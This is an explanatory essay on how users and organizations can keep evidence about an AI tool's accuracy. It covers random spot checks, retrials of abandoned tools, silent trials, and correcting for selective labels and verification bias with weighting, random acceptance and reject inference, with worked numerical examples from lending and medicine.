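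Trattner simulated this process with 1,000 different sets of assumptions. On average, people who heard that the assistant was always right and never saw it err checked 16 percent of claims. Those who heard that it made errors but never saw one checked 40 percent. Those who heard about errors and also saw them checked 57 percent. Ninety days later, without the assistant, the second group typically judged new claims more accurately than the first by 2.4 percentage points, and the third group by 3.6 points.

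These differences follow from the assumptions, and no experiment has yet tested the theory with real people. A randomized experiment in high-school mathematics, cited by Trattner, makes the loss of skill plausible. Students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone.

The theory also assumes that people always learn whether the assistant was right, even when they don't check, so it leaves out errors that nobody notices. Unnoticed errors and lost skill together would make overtrust harder to reverse. Suppose the analyst has trusted the assistant's answers and is now so out of practice that a check takes $12 worth of her time. If the error rate is 10 percent, an unchecked answer costs $10 on average, so not checking would be reasonable even if she learned the true rate.

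### When it is sensible not to check

One reply is that people should check less when an AI tool is usually right. Trattner makes this point about an assistant that people have always found correct, and the analyst's figures support it. If the chatbot is wrong 3 percent of the time, 1,000 unchecked answers cost her about $3,000, while checking them all would cost $5,000. She has no reason to feel guilty about saving the $2,000. She also isn't complacent by the usual definition, which is monitoring less than one should.

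How much she should check depends on the cost of an error as well as how often the chatbot is wrong. If an uncaught error cost $10,000 instead of $100, a $5 check would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.05 percent. Starting from the same open mind, she would need 1,998 clean checks before her estimate fell that low, so 18 would be far too few.

Rarely checking is efficient if, at the tool's true error rate, checks would cost more than they save. That doesn't determine whether the user could still find out that she was wrong. Suppose an update raises the chatbot's error rate from 3 to 10 percent. An analyst who had stopped checking was right to do so before the update, but she now loses $5 more per answer than she would by checking. She will soon notice if clients report most errors, but if the errors stay hidden, she will go on as before and could honestly give the same reason for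 her trust as she would have given before the update.

For this reason, a low rate of checking is weak evidence of overtrust on its own. An observer would also need to know the tool's current error rate, how serious its mistakes are, and how the user would learn of them. An analyst who checks one randomly chosen answer in 50 may look almost as trusting as a colleague who checks none, but her checks could show her if the chatbot gets worse.

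## How to recover the missing evidence

An analyst who checks one randomly chosen answer in 50 from her chatbot can calculate how many checks she needs to detect a change in its error rate. Suppose an update raises that rate from 3 to 10 percent. She would check 20 of the next 1,000 answers, with a 12 percent chance of finding no errors. If she made 50 checks, and went back to checking every answer if she found at least four errors, she would catch the change 75 percent of the time. If the error rate had stayed at 3 percent, the same rule would give her a false alarm 6 percent of the time.

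Checking 50 of every 1,000 answers costs her $250. At the old error rate, those checks save $150 on average by catching errors, so the evidence has a net cost of about $100. If she missed the update, she would lose $5,000 more over the next 1,000 answers than if she checked them all.

A user has to choose which answers to check at random, rather than by how suspicious they look. Even random checks do little good if they can't show whether an answer is right, as with a sales forecast for next year.

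### Retrials of abandoned tools

The paralegal who gave up on her chatbot will get no new answers to check unless she deliberately goes back to it. She could retest it after each major release on ten old questions whose answers she knows. At five minutes a question, this takes 50 minutes. The chatbot saves her time only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time, so she might decide to start using it again if it gets at least eight right. A version with 90 percent accuracy would pass 93 percent of the time, and one still at 60 percent would pass 17 percent of the time.

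The better version would save her three minutes a question. At 500 questions a year, the retrial is worth her time if she thinks there is more than about a 4 percent chance that the new version is that good.

She should fix the number of questions in advance, because stopping at the first bad answer would bring back the hot stove effect. If she saved only questions the chatbot once got wrong, the test will be unusually hard. The new version may also have learned the answers in training if they are online.

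Organizations seem to have little experience to draw on here. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI, found many calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire them.

### Running the AI silently

An organization can also run an AI on real cases and hide its recommendations from the people who decide. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, call this silent evaluation; others call it shadow mode. A British chest X-ray project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began by hiding the AI's output from radiologists, and the researchers reviewed it afterwards.

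Silent running lets people see how a tool performs before they trust it, or after they have stopped trusting it. It also keeps the AI's advice from influencing the result. Otherwise, a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the harm and make the warning look like a false alarm. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes silent running as a way to get evidence of how a tool performs locally, and calls the lack of such evidence a major gap in current practice.

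But silent running does not reveal the outcomes of rejected cases. Suppose a loan officer lends to 60 of 100 applicants while software runs silently beside her. The software would have lent to 50 of those 60 and to 20 of the 40 she refused. A year later, she can see whether the 10 borrowers it would have refused repaid their loans. She cannot see how the 20 applicants accepted only by the software would have done, although lending to such applicants may be the best reason to buy the software.

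A silent trial also can't show what people would do with the advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can test an AI's accuracy and reliability on incoming cases but can't directly establish whether the AI reduces pathologists' workload. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, but the ethics board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run these trials in very different ways and lack clear guidance.

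### Following up rejected cases

The loan officer's 20 unknown applicants are another case of the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome used to train or test a model. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Because judges choose whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample for testing a predictive model.

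The most direct remedy is to find out what happened in some of the rejected cases. Suppose a user follows 800 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations, and 680 of those 800 prove right. If she knows nothing about the 200 she rejected, the AI's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 68 percent, if all 200 were wrong, to 88 percent, if all were right. She picks 20 of the 200 at random, checks what happened, and finds that 12 were right.

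If she pools everything she has seen, she gets 692 right out of 820, or 84.4 percent. This is too high, because rejected recommendations make up a fifth of the total but only 2.4 percent of her data. She can correct this by weighting. She followed up one rejected recommendation in ten, so each of those cases should count ten times:

(680 + 10 × 12) / (800 + 10 × 20) = 800 / 1,000 = 80%

The weight of a case is 1 divided by the chance that she would see its outcome. Recommendations she followed have a weight of 1 because she sees all their outcomes.

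The estimate is still rough. Each follow-up stands for ten cases, so one more success would have raised the estimate to 81 percent. With 12 of 20 right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI's accuracy on the rejected recommendations is about 36 to 81 percent, which puts its overall accuracy between about 75 and 84 percent. If she had followed up 100 and found 60 right, the range for overall accuracy would be about 79 to 81 percent.

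She also can't tell from 20 follow-ups whether to keep overruling the AI. If the recommendations were yes or no, her decision was right in only 8 of the 20 cases, so she might do better by always following the AI. But the range for the AI's accuracy, 36 to 81 percent, includes 50, so she may be just as good as the AI in the cases where they disagree.

With a limited budget, she could choose the follow-ups that would teach her the most. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies this idea to the risk of very large losses, ranking unseen outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. She could also follow up more of the expensive or puzzling cases, as long as she chose at random within each group and weighted each group separately.

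### The same correction in medicine

Medical statisticians dealt with this problem long before machine learning. Doctors usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients who screen positive, so studies of the screening test suffer from verification bias. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain it with an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

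Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan therefore detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 percent. Begg and Greenes's method assumes that the unbiopsied patients in each group have cancer at the same rate as the biopsied ones. This gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The estimated sensitivity falls to 57 percent, and the estimated specificity rises from 58 to 91 percent.

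The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on five patients. It would have been 77 percent if the biopsies had found two cancers in patients with normal scans, 87 percent if they had found one, and 100 percent if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10 percent had the definitive test. After correction, the results were about as precise as those of a study of 100 people who all had the test.

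The method also assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans who worried them most, cancer would be rarer among the other 360. If 2 percent of those 360 had cancer, the true sensitivity would be about 85 percent, and the correction would have underestimated it enough to make a good scan seem poor. The user who chose her 20 follow-ups at random avoids this problem because her suspicions did not affect the selection.

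Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how much damage such hidden reasons can do. They trained three AI models to predict, from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), which emergency patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a patient who needed one of these procedures above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

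Among tested patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, the researchers used heart attacks, deaths and other serious events within 30 days as a substitute outcome. The models scored 0.38 to 0.48 for this group, so patients they rated as safer tended to do worse.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose patients for the test. A patient with a normal ECG is tested only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore appear to signal danger, and a model that uses only the ECG will apply that pattern to everyone. In a simulation, weighting patients by their ECGs alone did not prevent the reversal, but weighting by everything that influenced the testing decision did. A hospital that wants to use weighting therefore needs a record of why doctors ordered each test.

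### Cases that nobody follows up

Weighting fails for cases that have no chance of a follow-up, because the weight would be 1 divided by zero. Suppose 50 of the user's 200 rejected recommendations concern confidential matters that she can't investigate. Her 20 follow-ups come from the other 150, so each counts 7.5 times, and the 12 correct ones represent 90. She still doesn't know how many of the 50 confidential recommendations were correct, so even if she ignores sampling error, the AI's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 77 to 82 percent. Following up all 150 cases she can investigate would not narrow that range.

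Lenders often create such gaps with fixed rules. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined 1.8 million loan applications to the American company Lending Club in 2014. The lowest credit score among funded applicants was 662, and 66 percent of declined applications had lower scores. No weighting of the funded loans can show how those applicants would have repaid. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, make the same point about patients whom doctors never test, and add that weighted estimates become unstable even when testing is only very rare.

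When some outcomes are missing, it may be better to estimate a range for an algorithm's accuracy than a single figure. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask which conclusions about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Sometimes they can find a replacement that is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, in every possible case. An organization could then switch algorithms without knowing exactly how accurate either one is. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes could mislead regulators.

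### Accepting some cases at random

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, but it can approve some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of randomly approved loans from the lender Monedo to compare a credit model's apparent performance with how it would perform on typical applicants.

Testing the model only on previously accepted borrowers made it look better than it was. Estimates of its performance were typically off by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In a separate simulation, data from accepted borrowers gave an estimated default rate of 1.4 percent, while the actual rate among new borrowers was about 21 percent.

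Random loans cost money. Suppose a loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $500 if she defaults, so the lender breaks even when 83 percent repay. If 80 percent of borderline applicants would repay, 100 loans to them would lose about $2,000. If only half of the applicants further down would repay, 100 loans to them would lose $20,000. It is therefore cheaper to experiment with borderline applicants, but the results apply only to people near the cutoff, so the lender won't find the software's worst mistakes if they concern applicants far below it.

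### Guessing the outcomes

Lenders have long tried to avoid this expense by estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The crudest version counts them all as defaulters, much as a person does in constructivist coding. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model this way, 31 percent of the applicants it would accept were bad risks, compared with 24 percent when they ignored the rejected applicants. Their more careful method reduced the figure to 22 percent, and they call the potential of reject inference modest.

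Guesses about the missing outcomes helped more in evaluating a model than in training one. The evaluation method randomly assigns an outcome to each rejected applicant, with probabilities based on an earlier estimate of that person's risk, and measures the model's performance. It repeats this many times and averages the results. This reduced the typical error from 0.12 to 0.01. Using these evaluations to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by an estimated 8 percent or so. The random loans made it possible to check that the guesses worked.

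Without such a check, guessing can become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. None scored as low-risk, and the study treats this as evidence that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The result shows that the model's scores matched the earlier decisions, which could happen even if both were wrong.

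A more sophisticated approach is to find a fact about applicants that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the lender's decision, which statisticians call a shadow variable. In 2013, Bücker co-wrote an analysis of 9,780 applications to a German bank that used the number of months an applicant had lived at the same address as this variable. When he re-examined the analysis, he found that it barely predicted repayment. After weighting, the data held only as much information as about 154 equally weighted cases.

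None of the 13 facts the bank recorded would have worked, and neither would any of the six that Bücker tested at Lending Club. He argues that this was bound to happen because a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use any fact that predicts them, so the facts that don't influence its decisions are poor predictors of repayment.

### Rules for exploring

A user choosing between her own judgment and an AI tool can make a habit of exploring. Suppose she gets half of her tasks right on her own, and the tool has been right once in three tries. She could follow one of three well-known rules.

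She could give the tool a fixed share of her tasks, say 5 in every 100, chosen at random whatever she thinks of the tool. If the tool is right only 30 percent of the time, she will get one fewer correct answer per 100 tasks. If it is right 70 percent of the time, she will have 50 results after 1,000 tasks and will almost certainly see that the tool is better than she is. Because the testing never stops, she will keep losing correct answers while the tool is worse than she is, but she will also notice if a later version improves.

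Optimistic starting beliefs make her more patient at first. She might begin as if the tool had already succeeded four times in four tries. After one success in three real tries, her estimate is 5/7, or 71 percent, so she continues. Under this rule she gives up only when failures outnumber successes by five, which rarely happens with a tool that is right 70 percent of the time. With a tool that is right 30 percent of the time, she gives up after 12 or 13 tries on average and loses about two and a half correct answers. But once she has quit, her initial optimism does not lead her to try again, so she will not discover that a new version is better.

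Thompson sampling means choosing each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. If she started out treating every accuracy as equally likely for the tool, one success in three tries leaves a 31 percent chance that it is better than she is, so she gives it the next task with that probability. After one success in eight tries, the probability falls to 2 percent. Because she explores less as the evidence becomes clearer, she wastes less effort than if she gave the tool a fixed share of tasks.

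A person can follow a fixed share with a twenty-sided die, and an optimistic rule by keeping a tally. Thompson sampling requires a calculation after every result, so it is better suited to software that assigns tasks than to people. It can also nearly stop the use of a tool, since a tool with a 2 percent chance gets about one task in 50. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses a similar problem in an AI system, where one part blocks actions that it scores as poor and then learns only from the actions it allowed. Choosing at random among the allowed actions would not reveal which actions it was wrong to block, so the paper recommends a guaranteed minimum chance for every action. A user could combine Thompson sampling with a minimum of 5 percent, and no result would then need a weight above 20.

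Evidence that such rules help comes mainly from mathematics and simulations, and even there heavy exploration hurt slow learners. The bee experiment gives some reason to prefer a permanent rule, because players with selective feedback did not sustain their extra exploration.

### When a wrong decision harms someone

A diner can choose a restaurant at random, but a hospital can't send home patients with suspected heart attacks to test its software. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving every patient the definitive test may also be clinically or ethically inappropriate. It describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, which was invasive. The researchers monitored the other 74 for later signs of a clot. This is safer, but a small clot that dissolved by itself would be counted as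 no clot.

Randomization is easier to defend when experts don't know which choice is better for the patient, a condition that medical ethicists call equipoise. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the doctor is close to equipoise when a patient's chance of disease is just under the doctor's threshold for a biopsy. As with loans, experiments on such patients would reveal little about clearer cases.

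Sometimes the missing evidence is already available from other people's decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some decision makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random. A lenient officer lends to 900 of her 1,000 applicants, and a strict officer lends to 700 of his 1,000. The bank takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers and removes the 200 that its software rates as riskiest. It knows whether each of the remaining 700 repaid, so it can compare their default rate with that of the strict officer's 700. If 56 of the software's 700 defaulted and 70 of the strict officer's did, the software's selection was better.

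This comparison requires no extra loans, but it works only if the officers receive similar applicants. It also gives no evidence about the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused.

A hospital can also test an AI on past cases with known answers. This harms nobody, but the known answers tend to come from patients whom doctors chose to test. Schubert and colleagues trained another set of models on records from a Chinese hospital, where every patient had received the invasive heart test. The model for unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, scored 0.31 on untested patients elsewhere. Models for heart attacks that are easier to see on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71. Past cases are therefore a better test when signs of the disease appear in the data the AI receives.

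When no outcome exists, researchers can ask experts what would probably have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients with brain injuries whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates AI models against real outcomes where these are certain and against experts' judgments elsewhere. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests relying on experts where they consistently make the same decision. But if doctors all wrongly believe that a certain kind of patient can't recover, an AI that correctly disagrees with them will get a bad score.
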